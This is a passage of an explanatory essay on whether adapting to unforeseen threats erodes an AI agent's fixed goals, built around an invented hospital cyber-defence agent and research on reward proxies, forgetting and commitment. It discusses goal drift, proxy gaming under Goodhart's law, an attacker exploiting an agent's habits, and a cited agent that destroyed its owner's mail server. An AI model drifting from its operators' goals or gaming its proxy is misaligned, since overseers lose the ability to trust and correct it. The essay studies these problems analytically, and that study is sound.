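# Whether adapting to new threats necessarily erodes an agent's fixed goals

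## Threats, adaptation and fixed goals

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Many agents have adversaries who find new ways to attack. An agent that keeps only its original defences will eventually meet an attack they do not cover, so it has to adapt. It is an open question whether adapting can change only the agent's methods or must in time change its goals too. The question matters in practice because engineers now train software agents to defend computer networks and want them to keep up with attackers.

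### A hospital network under attack

In an invented case, a hospital puts a software agent in charge of defending its network. The agent's job is to keep clinical services (patient records, medication orders, scans) available to authorised staff. It monitors traffic and logins, and it can remove malware, rebuild a machine from a clean copy, or disconnect a machine from the network. Malware then arrives through the software that updates the bedside infusion pumps, a route the agent's designers had not anticipated. The agent disconnects three wards from the network, which stops the malware from spreading but means that nurses on those wards can no longer see medication orders.

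Cutting off the wards is a *threat response*, meaning something an agent does to prevent or limit harm from an adversary or a hostile condition. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* that isolating or rebuilding compromised machines can limit an intrusion but disrupt service for legitimate users. The University of New Mexico Health System faced this conflict on 26 October 2026. Greig (2026), in *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*, relays local reports that employees received phone alerts telling them to unplug all desktops and take their mobile devices off the hospital Wi-Fi. The system diverted ambulances for about two hours. According to ABC News' *Cybersecurity issue forces New Mexico hospital to divert patients and close clinics* (2026), it also cancelled appointments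 at its more than 30 clinics, and the state had no emergency department able to treat the most serious injuries. These measures don't imply that the hospital had stopped caring about its patients, because an agent can respond drastically to a threat while keeping the same goal.

If the invented agent reconnects the wards in the morning and would act the same way next time, it has responded without adapting. *Adaptation* is a lasting change in the agent that results from what it has encountered and alters its later responses. If the agent instead learns from the incident to isolate a ward at the first odd message from a pump, it has adapted. Because the pump route was on nobody's list, this is also *open-ended adaptation*, which is adaptation to threats that the agent's builders could not have listed in advance. A program that matches known attacks to prepared replies does not need it. *Beyond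 Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) gives the usual reason for wanting more than such a program: explicit models of attackers go out of date as attackers evolve.

A *goal* is the standard by which outcomes count as better or worse for the agent. For the hospital's agent, a night on which every ward keeps its records is better than a night on which two wards lose them. A *commitment* is a goal or constraint that the agent should keep even when circumstances favour dropping it. The hospital might require that the agent never cut the emergency department off from patient records without a doctor's consent. This rule matters during an attack, when cutting the department off would be the quickest fix.

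*Erosion* is a change that leaves an agent pursuing or honouring its goal less and that the goal does not call for. Taking the scan server down for an hour to save the records system is not erosion, because it serves the goal. If, after a year of attacks, the agent takes wards offline for hours when minutes would be enough, and the hospital's wishes have not changed, its goal has eroded. But if the attacks have become worse, the longer outages may now be justified. The two cases can look identical from outside, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) observes of military planning systems, so distinguishing a changed goal from a changed plan requires separate tests. Erosion is also narrower than goal drift, which *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) defines for language-model agents by behaviour alone, as divergence from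 the agent's written instructions.

### Who judges the changes, and by what measure

The *evaluator* is the part of a system, or the outside process, that decides which changes the agent keeps. In the hospital, it might be a program that tests new versions of the agent on recorded attacks every night and installs the one with the best score.

In the standard picture of a learning agent, the measure of success lies outside the agent. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a "critic" that reports to the learning part of the agent how well it is doing against a fixed performance standard. The agent must not adjust this standard to fit its own behaviour. Learning therefore cannot erode the standard, but it can weaken the agent's adherence to it. The chapter describes an agent's utility function, its internal scoring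 of outcomes, as essentially an internalized version of the outside measure, and this internal version may be wrong or may change. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) drops the clean separation. A real agent is made of the same modifiable stuff as its surroundings, which lets it improve itself but also leads Demski and Garrabrant to ask how it could be sure of not altering its original goals in undesirable ways. Erosion concerns the goal the agent in fact pursues, so a fixed standard outside the agent does not settle whether erosion has occurred.

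The evaluator has a further difficulty, which is that it can rarely observe the goal itself. "Clinical services stay reachable for legitimate staff" is not a number that a network reports. So evaluators use a *proxy*, a measurable signal that takes the place of the goal. Mujtaba and colleagues give the standard one for CAGE 2, a widely used simulated network for training defenders. At each time step the defender receives the reward

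r = −0.1(H − 1) − S − B − 10I

where H and S are the numbers of ordinary machines and servers in the attacker's hands, B is 1 if the defender has rebuilt any machine and 0 otherwise, and I is 1 if the attacker has carried out an action that degrades service. The best possible score is 0. By this arithmetic one rebuild costs as much as leaving one ordinary machine compromised for ten steps. Carried over to the hospital, a rebuild would also cost the same for a kiosk in the lobby as for the server that holds the medication orders.

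Bates and colleagues complain that such scores contain "potentially arbitrary numerical equivalences". They also point out that an attacker can seize a third machine and lose it again within a single step, in which case a score taken at the end of the step counts only two compromised machines. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a finer measure, in which an outside party rated the hosts from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Shutting down an application subtracts the host's availability rating from the defender's score, and restricting the host's connections subtracts half of that. This would distinguish the kiosk from the medication server, though it still doesn't measure whether a patient receives the right dose.

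An imperfect proxy becomes harmful when an agent optimizes for it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and might find ways to take them even at the cost of losing the game. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this problem as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone optimizes for it. They include an adversarial variety, in which other agents manipulate the proxy. An attacker who understood the hospital agent's habits could send odd messages from a few pumps, let the agent isolate the wards, and cause an outage without breaking into anything else.

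### How a learned system changes

A learned system is essentially a formula with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts them using a *training signal*, a number that measures how good or bad an output was. The signal can be a reward, where higher is better, or a loss, where lower is better. In the usual method, each update moves every parameter a little in the direction that would have improved the signal.

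The parameters are not labelled by task, and those that make the hospital's agent suspicious of pump traffic may also affect how it treats a nurse's login at three in the morning. An update aimed at the pumps changes those parameters anyway, and the training signal for the pump task contains no information about nurses.

A toy calculation shows how training on a new task can worsen performance on an old one. A system has two parameters, *a* and *b*. The old task, admitting legitimate nurses, is done perfectly when *a* = 1 and has loss (*a* − 1)². The new task, stopping the pump attack, is done perfectly when *a* + *b* = 3 and has loss (*a* + *b* − 3)². After training on the old task, the system has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Training on the new task alone then raises both parameters equally, because they affect its loss equally, until *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The new loss falls to 0, but the old loss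 rises from 0 to 1. Training on both losses together would have reached *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, which serves both tasks perfectly. If the system had only the parameter *a*, and the new task needed *a* = 3, no setting would serve both perfectly.

Neural networks, the systems of layered parameters behind most current AI, can rapidly and drastically lose what they had learned when they learn something new. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces the history. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) showed that they do not, even after small amounts of new training. The same network can learn both tasks when it alternates between them in training,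 so in such cases the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity.

In these experiments, networks forget skills or bodies of knowledge, so the results bear only indirectly on goals. If an agent learned its goal of keeping services reachable through training, that goal is stored in parameters that later updates can change, and forgetting is one way the agent could lose it. Whether goals are as fragile as skills is a separate empirical question. A learned agent's behaviour can also change without any change to its parameters. Mujtaba and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged and mix its recommendations with those of a second policy that favours protecting critical servers. The second policy has a weight between 0 and 1 that can shift during an attack. Such a shift would count as adaptation only if it persisted after the attack; otherwise it is part of the threat response.

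### Three readings of "necessarily"

The claim that adaptation necessarily erodes goals can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave another untouched.

On the *universal reading*, open-ended adaptation erodes the fixed goals of every possible agent that undergoes it. One counterexample would be enough to refute this. It could be a purely mathematical construction, but the agent must adapt to threats nobody listed in advance, so a thermostat with a fixed target does not qualify. Observed cases of erosion, however many, cannot establish the universal reading, which requires an argument whose premises are all true.

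The *learned-goals reading* restricts the claim to agents that learned their goals. An agent whose goal is in hand-written code that no update can change would refute the universal reading but not this one. Refuting the learned-goals reading requires an agent that learned its goal, then adapted to unforeseen threats and kept the goal. Such an agent would also refute the universal reading. Showing that it kept the goal is hard, because good behaviour in a set of tests does not prove it.

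The *tendency reading* is that adaptation tends strongly to erode goals under realistic conditions, with imperfect proxies, limited capacity and adversaries who influence what the agent learns from. A single counterexample would not refute this. Refuting it would take a broad range of realistic systems in which erosion is rare or slight, or in which practical precautions prevent it. Its defenders must also define "realistic" and "strongly" in advance, or no finding could count as evidence against it. This is probably the reading that matters most to a hospital deciding whether to install the agent.

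In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) report that many had thought catastrophic forgetting was an inevitable feature of such networks. They trained networks that kept old skills while learning new ones, on handwritten-digit tasks and a series of Atari games, by slowing learning on the parameters that mattered most for the old tasks. In the toy calculation, letting *a* move at one ninth of the speed of *b* brings the system to rest at *a* = 1.2, *b* = 1.8, with an old loss of 0.04 instead of 1.

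That refuted the universal claim about forgetting, but the tendency to forget remained. Ten years later, *A Deafening Silence* (2026) still says that continued training of language models "inevitably" induces forgetting. It then removes between 39.4% and 67.9% of that forgetting, in seven training set-ups, by changing one setting of the training algorithm for one layer. "Inevitably" can therefore only describe what happens in ordinary practice.

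In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that a network can learn without forgetting if the training signal covers the old material and the network has room to spare. They trained a small model on four simple tasks in sequence, and its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. When they mixed in examples of the earlier tasks that the model had generated itself, the forgetting disappeared. But a model already trained close to the limit of what it could store had to give up English to gain Spanish, whatever the method. The same may or may not be true of goals, but a yes-or-no debate about whether adaptation necessarily erodes them can overlook conditions like these.

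There is less evidence about goals themselves than about forgetting, so it is useful to look at neighbouring cases. The immune system has to change to fight pathogens that no ancestor of the body ever met, while leaving the body's own tissue alone. It combines open-ended adaptation with a fixed constraint, though it is debatable whether an immune system has goals at all. Intrusion detection, the automated search for signs of attack in a network's activity, is close to the hospital example. Normal activity keeps changing, so the detector has to keep revising what it treats as normal, and an attacker may try to influence those revisions. Adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, allows something closer to a controlled experiment. Researchers can compare models with and without this training and measure what else changed along with resistance to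 attack.

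## When a changed response counts as a changed goal

In January, the hospital's agent ignores an occasional odd message from an infusion pump. By June, it isolates a ward whenever one arrives. Nurses lose their medication orders more often, and the hospital wants to know whether the agent still has its original goal. There are at least five possible explanations for the new behaviour, and not all of them involve a change of goal.

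### Five explanations for one change

Suppose the hospital has also told the agent to keep patient records private, and the agent scores losses in points. Isolating a ward costs 5 points, because nurses lose access to records. An attack that spreads costs 100, because intruders can copy the records. If *p* is the probability that an odd message signals a real attack, and isolation always stops the attack, the agent should isolate the ward when

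100*p* > 5

or in other words when *p* is above 0.05. In January the agent put *p* at 0.02. It expected to lose 2 points by waiting, so it left the ward connected. Any of the following changes would make it isolate the ward in June.

| What changed | Estimated *p* | Loss if the attack spreads | Expected loss from waiting | Cost of isolating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plan: attackers now use the pumps more often | 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
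| New weighting: privacy counts three times as much | 0.02 | 300 | 6 | 5 |
| New reading: printed medication orders count as access | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Lost skill: the agent mistakes harmless messages for dangerous ones | 0.10 (really 0.02) | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Changed goal: the agent prefers a quiet network to a working one | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | −5 |

In every row, waiting has a higher expected loss than isolating, so the agent isolates the ward. A longer record of isolated wards would not help much in telling whether the probability or the loss had changed, because the decision depends on the two multiplied together, and doubling either has the same effect.

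Whether a new weighting is a changed goal depends on whether it still follows the hospital's standard. The hospital might want privacy to count for more while a well-known politician is a patient, and an agent that raises the weight during the stay is following that standard. If the agent triples the weight permanently because its training contained many privacy breaches, it ranks outcomes differently from the hospital, so its goal has changed and its concern for the nurses' access has eroded.

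### Tests that separate the explanations

Engineers can check whether an agent has changed only its plan by changing its circumstances and seeing whether its behaviour changes in response. If they show it that a software update has made the pumps safe, an agent that had only changed its plan will stop isolating wards. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) describes a suitable case, in which a simulated drone ship protects merchant vessels from pirates and can reach only one of four simultaneous attacks. It then receives a memo saying that more merchant vessels now carry water cannons and can defend themselves. If the drone ship heads for a different vessel with the memo than without it, the information has changed its plan, and there is no reason to think its goal has changed.

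The drone ship has a standing order to stop pirate attacks, but the order does not specify which of four attacks to stop. Jones and colleagues compared going to the nearest attack, going to the vessel with the highest ransom value, and going where intervention would save the most ransom on average. The last did best over 1,000 simulated runs. An agent that switched between these policies would still be following the order. If an agent has instead reinterpreted its goal, the goal needs clarifying. In the hospital, engineers can explain that printed orders do not count as access. An agent that had misread its goal should then reconnect the wards. This test isn't conclusive, since an agent with a changed goal might also comply if it still follows instructions.

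To detect a new weighting, engineers can give the January and June versions of the agent the same choices, with all the probabilities stated. They might ask how many ward-hours of access each version would give up to prevent one privacy breach. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) offers 4,335 such choices between conflicting values, set in 394 simulated environments. It also found that a language model can show strikingly different values when it acts as an agent than when it answers multiple-choice questions. The hospital should therefore test the agent at work in a copy of the network rather than rely on a questionnaire.

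An agent that is committed to a rule can have nearly the same average results as one that only gives the rule a weight. In another of Jones and colleagues' simulations, a ship with urgent orders to return to port has lost a sailor overboard and can search only until its fuel runs low. One policy weighs the value of a rescue against the value of reaching port, while another never abandons a sailor once the ship has spotted one. With suitable weights, the two policies achieve nearly the same numbers of rescues and safe returns, but the weighing policy sometimes turns back with the sailor in sight. Similarly, an agent that honours the rule about the emergency department could have the same monthly figures as one that only gives the department a high weight. To tell them apart, the hospital has to create the rare case in which breaking the rule would be advantageous.

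To check whether an agent has lost skill rather than changed its goal, engineers can offer it several finished plans, explain the consequences of each, and let it choose. An agent that chooses well but performs badly on its own has probably kept its goal. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that destroyed its own mail server while trying to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. The study attributes this partly to a lack of common sense, as the agent failed to realise that its owner would lose the use of the server too. But it also describes a conflict between obeying the owner and protecting the other person's secret. If the agent had chosen the same action after someone explained the consequences, poor understanding alone would not have explained the choice.

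An agent's goal has changed if the agent knows the facts, understands what the hospital meant and can do the job, but still chooses an outcome that the hospital's standard ranks lower. A simple test in the invented case is to make the agent certain that no attack is under way, so that *p* is 0 and waiting carries no risk. The agents in the first four rows of the table then leave the ward connected, while the agent that prefers a quiet network still isolates it. Subtler changes would be harder to detect, because most altered goals lead to the same choice as the original in easy cases.

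These tests work only if the agent believes what the engineers tell it and behaves in the test as it does in service. Adapting to adversaries makes the first condition harder to meet, because an agent that has learned that attackers forge reassuring messages has good reason to doubt a message saying that the pumps are safe. There is also no agreed standard for interpreting the results. Richard and colleagues found that military testing has no accepted criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation, although researchers have proposed several numerical measures. They add that when a planning system changes priorities at one level of command, it also changes the tasks of the levels below, so the uncertainty spreads to those levels.

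### When to give up a plan

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied the related problem of when an agent should stick to a plan. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, summarises the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory, in which an agent's three basic attitudes are beliefs, desires and intentions. An intention commits the agent to acting in a certain way. It also saves thought, because the agent can ignore options that conflict with that intention. If the hospital's agent intends to rebuild the scan server tonight, it need not consider conflicting uses of that server.

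Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. A filter removes options that conflict with the current plan, and an override lets especially important ones through. When an option gets through, the agent reconsiders its plan but may still keep it. Cariani points out that the override is only worth having if it takes less effort than full deliberation, so it must be an imperfect guide to what deliberation would recommend. An agent will therefore sometimes keep a plan when full deliberation about the same goal would have favored dropping it, so keeping the plan doesn't show that the goal has changed.

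*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it may drop a goal. According to the summary in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991), a "fanatically" committed agent keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or cannot achieve it. An agent with a "relativized" commitment may also drop the goal when it believes some other specified condition holds, such as that the reason for the goal has disappeared.

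Rao and Georgeff distinguish three strategies of their own. Suppose the hospital's agent intends to restore the scan server from a backup copy:

- A *blindly committed* agent continues until it believes the server is restored, even if it learns that the backup is unusable.
- A *single-minded* agent also stops if it comes to believe that restoring the server is impossible.
- An *open-minded* agent keeps the intention only while restoring the server remains one of its goals, so it stops if the hospital moves its scans to another site.

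An agent may reasonably drop an intention that it has achieved, that has become impossible, or that it no longer has a reason to pursue. It may have lost its reason because the hospital moved the scans, or because it no longer cares whether doctors can see them. The deeper goal has changed only if the agent no longer cares.

In this literature, commitment mostly applies to means, or to ends that an agent can complete. The hospital's rule about the emergency department is different, since the agent never finishes complying with it. Rao and Georgeff's basic system assumes that agents eventually give up every intention. They acknowledge that this includes intentions to maintain some condition, and suggest a restriction that would exempt them. They also allow an agent to mix strategies, for example by being open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means it has chosen. Such an agent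 could persist with each plan while its ends changed, so persistence with plans is weak evidence of a stable goal.

### Bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested agents with different degrees of commitment to their plans. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear and an agent earns points by filling them. *Bold* agents finished their current plan before reconsidering it, *cautious* agents reconsidered after every step, and others fell in between. They varied how fast the world changed and measured effectiveness as the share of available points an agent earned.

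In slowly changing worlds, bold agents did better because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better because they noticed when a hole had vanished and could turn to a new one, while bold agents kept heading towards holes that no longer existed.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack later repeated the work in a more complex Tileworld, where agents also had to manage fuel and could earn more by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. She ran 51 trials for each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, or 7,854 trials in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 time steps, where one step is the time the agent needs to move one unit of distance.

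Pollack confirmed that commitment can help, but her results differ from Kinny and Georgeff's in fast-changing worlds. The most committed agent beat the least committed one on average at every rate of change, though the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest settings. Its advantage grew as the world sped up, peaked, and then shrank. Pollack explains the peak by two effects of faster change. The agent has more options to consider and less time to deliberate, which favours commitment, but missing an opportunity also does more harm, which favours reconsidering. She used a different version of the filter and a different world, and either may explain the disagreement.

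An agent can also adjust its own commitment. Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001) describes a Tileworld agent that estimated at each moment whether reconsidering was worth the time. It outperformed agents with fixed policies, but Schut and Wooldridge assumed that it knew the statistical pattern of changes in its world and that this pattern stayed the same. An agent facing threats that nobody could list in advance doesn't have that knowledge.

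In all of these experiments, the researchers fixed the scoring rule. Some papers on Tileworld call filling a particular hole a "goal", but the agents' underlying goal was to score points. A cautious agent might abandon one hole after another and still pursue points as steadily as a bold one. Frequent changes of plan are therefore compatible with a stable goal, and in some worlds pursuing it well requires them. The experiments do not show that a goal would survive learning, because nothing the agents did or encountered could change the scoring rule.

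### Ashby's essential variables

On one influential account, adaptation requires a fixed standard. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), began with *essential variables*, his term for quantities closely tied to an organism's survival, such as its temperature and blood sugar. As Di Paolo (2006) puts it in a lecture on Ashby, behaviour is adaptive if it helps keep these variables within viable limits.

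In Ashby's example, a kitten that first meets a fire may sniff at the flames or walk into them. An experienced cat sits where the fire warms its skin without burning it, and moves as the fire grows or dies down. The cat has learned new behaviour, but its skin can tolerate the same temperatures as before. Ashby distinguished learning such behaviour from later using it, which is close to the distinction between adaptation and threat response.

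Ashby proposed that when an organism's existing responses fail, parts of it change until its essential variables are back within their limits, and then the changes stop. The personal website Strix Research illustrates the idea with *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled animal that lives in a tube. If something irritates it, it may bend away, then reverse the current of water around its mouth, then contract, and finally leave its tube, trying each response after the previous one has failed.

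In this account, only the limits distinguish an adaptation from any other change. If the hospital's agent must restore access to medication orders within ten minutes, that limit determines which of its new habits are improvements. If the agent changed the limit to ten hours, its task would be easier, but Ashby would have had no reason to call the change adaptive.

If adaptation means keeping fixed limits, the claim that adaptation necessarily erodes goals is false by definition. This proves very little, because an attack could still cause a lasting change that moved the limits, and the hospital would still have a problem whatever Ashby called the change.

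A more serious difficulty is that the fixed limits need not be the agent's goals. An animal may start to pursue food it used to avoid in order to keep its blood sugar up, so what it pursues changes while the limits on its blood sugar stay fixed. Likewise, if the hospital's evaluator keeps any version of the agent that leaves records reachable 99% of the time, it could keep one that ignores the rule about the emergency department. Ashby's account therefore supports the conclusion that adaptation can preserve whatever the limits cover, if something enforces them. Ashby doubted that survival was a sufficient standard for people. He asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, and thought the question hard to answer.

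### Agents that choose new goals

Some agents seem to contradict Ashby's picture because their designers want them to change goals. Research on *goal reasoning* studies agents that choose their own objectives when something unexpected happens. Aha (2018) describes a common four-step design in *Goal Reasoning*. The agent detects a difference between what it expected and what it observes, looks for an explanation, formulates a new goal, and decides which of its goals to pursue next.

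Aha's group tested the design on an underwater vehicle with orders to survey an area. A simulated surface vessel sometimes sent out sonar pings, a sign that it was hunting the vehicle. The vehicle then adopted the goal of reaching a safe point. When the pings stopped, it returned to the survey. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in six trials at sea, half of which involved a hostile vessel.

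The vehicle changed its goal twice in the field's terminology, but probably not in the sense that matters for erosion. Its designers had written the rule that made it retreat in response to pings and had given the retreat a high priority, and the vehicle resumed the survey once the threat had gone. It also did not adapt, since the encounter left no lasting change in how it would respond to the next one.

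Another of Aha's systems, which controls aircraft in simulated combat, has an explicit fixed standard. Its designers gave it a list of "desires", such as staying safe and disrupting enemy movements, and functions that score how well the situation satisfies each one. A goal is a set of preferred scores, and the system can switch between goals as the battle develops. It won 165 and lost 5 of 200 simulated battles against an agent that former fighter pilots had helped design. So an agent can benefit from changing its immediate objectives often while its standard stays the same.

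These examples are weaker evidence about open-ended adaptation, because hand-written rules cannot anticipate every threat. Aha's group wants to rely on them less. Some researchers have used reinforcement learning to teach agents which goals to select in strategy games. The reward then serves as the fixed standard, and it has the same problems as any proxy. Aha warns that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and calls for guarantees that agents' choices will stay consistent with their operators' intentions. He adds that this is harder to guarantee when designers cannot predict every situation, and harder still when the agents keep learning.

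### Goals that no longer fit the agent's model of the world

Sometimes there is no clear answer to whether an agent has kept its original standard. Suppose the hospital's agent represents the network as a list of machines, each either clean or infected, and its goal is to keep the important machines clean. Attackers then begin to steal login sessions, which let them read records without infecting any machine. To defend against them, the agent needs a new model built around users, sessions and permissions, and that model may not include the category "clean machine".

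In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains and how it works. If the agent replaces that model, a goal that refers to things in the old model may be undefined in the new one. In de Blanc's example, an agent that understands classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and it is no longer obvious how the agent should evaluate a given state.

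One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. For the hospital, the goal might be that the monitoring screen shows every service as available. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because such a signal is only a proxy, which the agent might manipulate.

He proposes translating the goal instead. If *U* gives the value of each state in the old model, the agent needs a map φ from states in the new model to states in the old one. It can then value a new state *s* at *U*(φ(*s*)). Because the match may be uncertain, φ can assign a new state to several old ones with different probabilities, and the agent averages their values, weighted by probability. De Blanc chooses φ together with a map in the other direction, so that each model reproduces the other's predictions about the effects of actions and the agent's observations as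 closely as possible.

He tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of a search program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the new middle square with the old second square with probability 0.503 and the old third square with probability 0.496. The translated goal gives a value of 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 to every other square, as most people would expect.

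A different goal would have translated less cleanly. If the agent had aimed to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would give the five new squares values of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The agent would now regard the middle square as about half as good as its target, although nothing in the old model had an intermediate value. It is unclear whether that counts as erosion, because the original goal did not rank a square the agent did not know existed. The hospital's agent would have the same difficulty deciding how bad a stolen session is compared with an infected machine.

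The hospital can still run a partial test in situations that both models can describe. The translated goal should rank outcomes there as the original did, and a reversal would mean the goal had changed. In other situations, the hospital would have to decide what it wants. If two models have exactly the same structure, De Blanc requires the translation to preserve it completely, so the agent can replace its model without any loss to its goal. The goal is at risk when the new model has no good counterpart for what the goal described. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, so it would not cover a defender that had to install new monitoring tools to see the stolen sessions.

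## The argument that adaptation must change goals

One argument for the universal reading, that open-ended adaptation erodes every agent's goals, has five premises:

1. To meet threats that nobody could list in advance, an agent must be able to change its own parts.
2. If any part is exempt from change, there are threats that the agent cannot answer.
3. Whatever fixes the agent's goals is among the parts it must be able to change.
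4. Changes last because they work against threats, not because they serve the goal.
5. Such changes accumulate.

If all five premises are true, the goal is exposed to a long series of changes that nobody selected for its sake, and one of them should eventually damage it. Premises 1 to 3 show at most that the goal can change, so the conclusion that it will change depends on premises 4 and 5.

### Whether adapting means rewriting oneself

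Something in an agent has to change before it can do better the next time it meets an attack, but the change can be very small.

Suppose the hospital's agent counts odd pump messages and how many of them turn out to be attacks, and isolates a ward whenever the proportion of attacks is above 0.05. In January it has seen 100 messages and 2 attacks, so it leaves the ward connected. Then 20 more messages arrive, and 10 of them are attacks. The proportion is now 12 in 120, or 0.10, so the agent isolates the ward. It has adapted, but only the two counts in its memory have changed.

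In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) define a policy as a rule that takes an agent's whole history of actions and observations and returns its next action. They describe ordinary learning programs as following a single policy throughout. In Q-learning, a standard method, the program keeps revising its estimates of how good each action is in each situation. It comes to respond differently to the same situation because its history has grown, not because the rule has changed.

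A defender of premise 1 can reply that a fixed rule may be too weak. Counting pump messages does not help detect stolen login sessions, so the agent might need a new monitoring tool or a new way of weighing evidence. This shows that more flexible agents can cope with more threats, but not that an agent must be able to rewrite everything. Premise 1 is therefore true if an agent's "parts" include its memory, but unproven if they mean its whole program.

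The objection is weaker than it seems, however, because a fixed procedure may still change an agent's goal. If training counts as part of the agent, a neural network in training also follows one fixed procedure, but its goal may be in the parameters that the procedure changes.

### What can stay fixed

The best reason to think that no part of an agent can be exempt from adaptation is that adversaries look for whatever stays the same. If attackers learn that the hospital's agent needs a doctor's consent to cut off the emergency department, they have a reason to break in there when every doctor is busy, because the agent can't cut the department off until one consents.

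But an agent can adapt to unforeseen threats without being able to counter all of them. The hospital may prefer occasionally losing some records to having an agent that drops the rule under pressure. Premise 2 is a reason for a changeable goal only if the agent has to survive every possible threat, and no real agent has to.

It would also be odd to answer a threat by changing the goal, because the goal determines what counts as harm. If the agent stops caring whether nurses can see their medication orders, it hasn't prevented an outage. It has only stopped counting the outage as a loss. (Extortion, which works by exploiting what the victim wants, is a partial exception.)

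Some limits on change may even help an agent adapt. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) treats a self-modifying agent as moving through a series of model families, each containing the hypotheses the agent can represent at that stage. Learning is guaranteed to work whatever the data look like only if one ceiling limits the capacity of every family the agent can reach, where capacity is roughly the variety of patterns a family can fit. Without a ceiling, the agent might fit any finite set of corrections perfectly and still get the next case wrong. The ceiling isn't a goal, but an adaptable agent does better to keep it fixed.

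### Programs that play against themselves

In self-play, a program's strategy can keep changing while the standard for success stays fixed. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with the rules and random moves. Whenever its play improved, so did its opponent's, which exposed weaknesses that nobody had listed in advance and that it then had to fix. Throughout, a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and nothing that happened in a game could change these values. With this fixed standard, the program still reached the state of the art in several games at once, which Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) cite in *AGI Safety Literature Review* as a sign of growing generality in AI.

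AlphaZero contains a neural network that estimates who is winning, and training changes that network constantly. But the rules determine the result of a finished game, both during training and when the program looks ahead in play, so a real result can correct a bad estimate. This is a counterexample to premise 3. It also counts against premise 2, at least within the game, since no opening, however strong, requires the program to redefine checkmate.

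Chess is unusually convenient, though, because the opponent can only make legal moves and so can't tamper with the scoring, and because the rules define winning exactly. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, contrasts chess with the physical world on the second point. A designer who knows the whole environment, as in chess, can define the goal in terms of it. An agent in the physical world has to learn a model of its environment, so its designer can only supply descriptions for the agent to match against the model it learns. One of Hibbard's examples is a goal with the value 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must first learn to recognise John Smith and his health. If nothing in its model fits the description, it fails or keeps searching.

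For goals like this, keeping the wording fixed does not fix what the agent pursues. The sentence "clinical services stay available to authorised staff" could stay in read-only memory for ten years while the agent's idea of "available" shifted with every attack. De Blanc described a more severe form of this problem, in which an agent's old goal has no clear place in its new model of the world. Self-play is therefore a good guide to such goals only if, in place of the rules of chess, something regularly checks the agent's interpretation against what the hospital means. A panel of nurses could do that, but more slowly than a chess program scores a game, and attackers might deceive the panel too.

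### Why an agent might protect its goal

Premise 4 fits the hospital's nightly testing program well. If the recorded attacks contain no nurses, the program will keep a version of the agent that isolates wards far too readily. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property* describes a related conflict, in which changes that improve an agent's performance now can undermine its ability to learn later. Human feedback and written rules then stop working, because they work only on an agent that can still learn from them.

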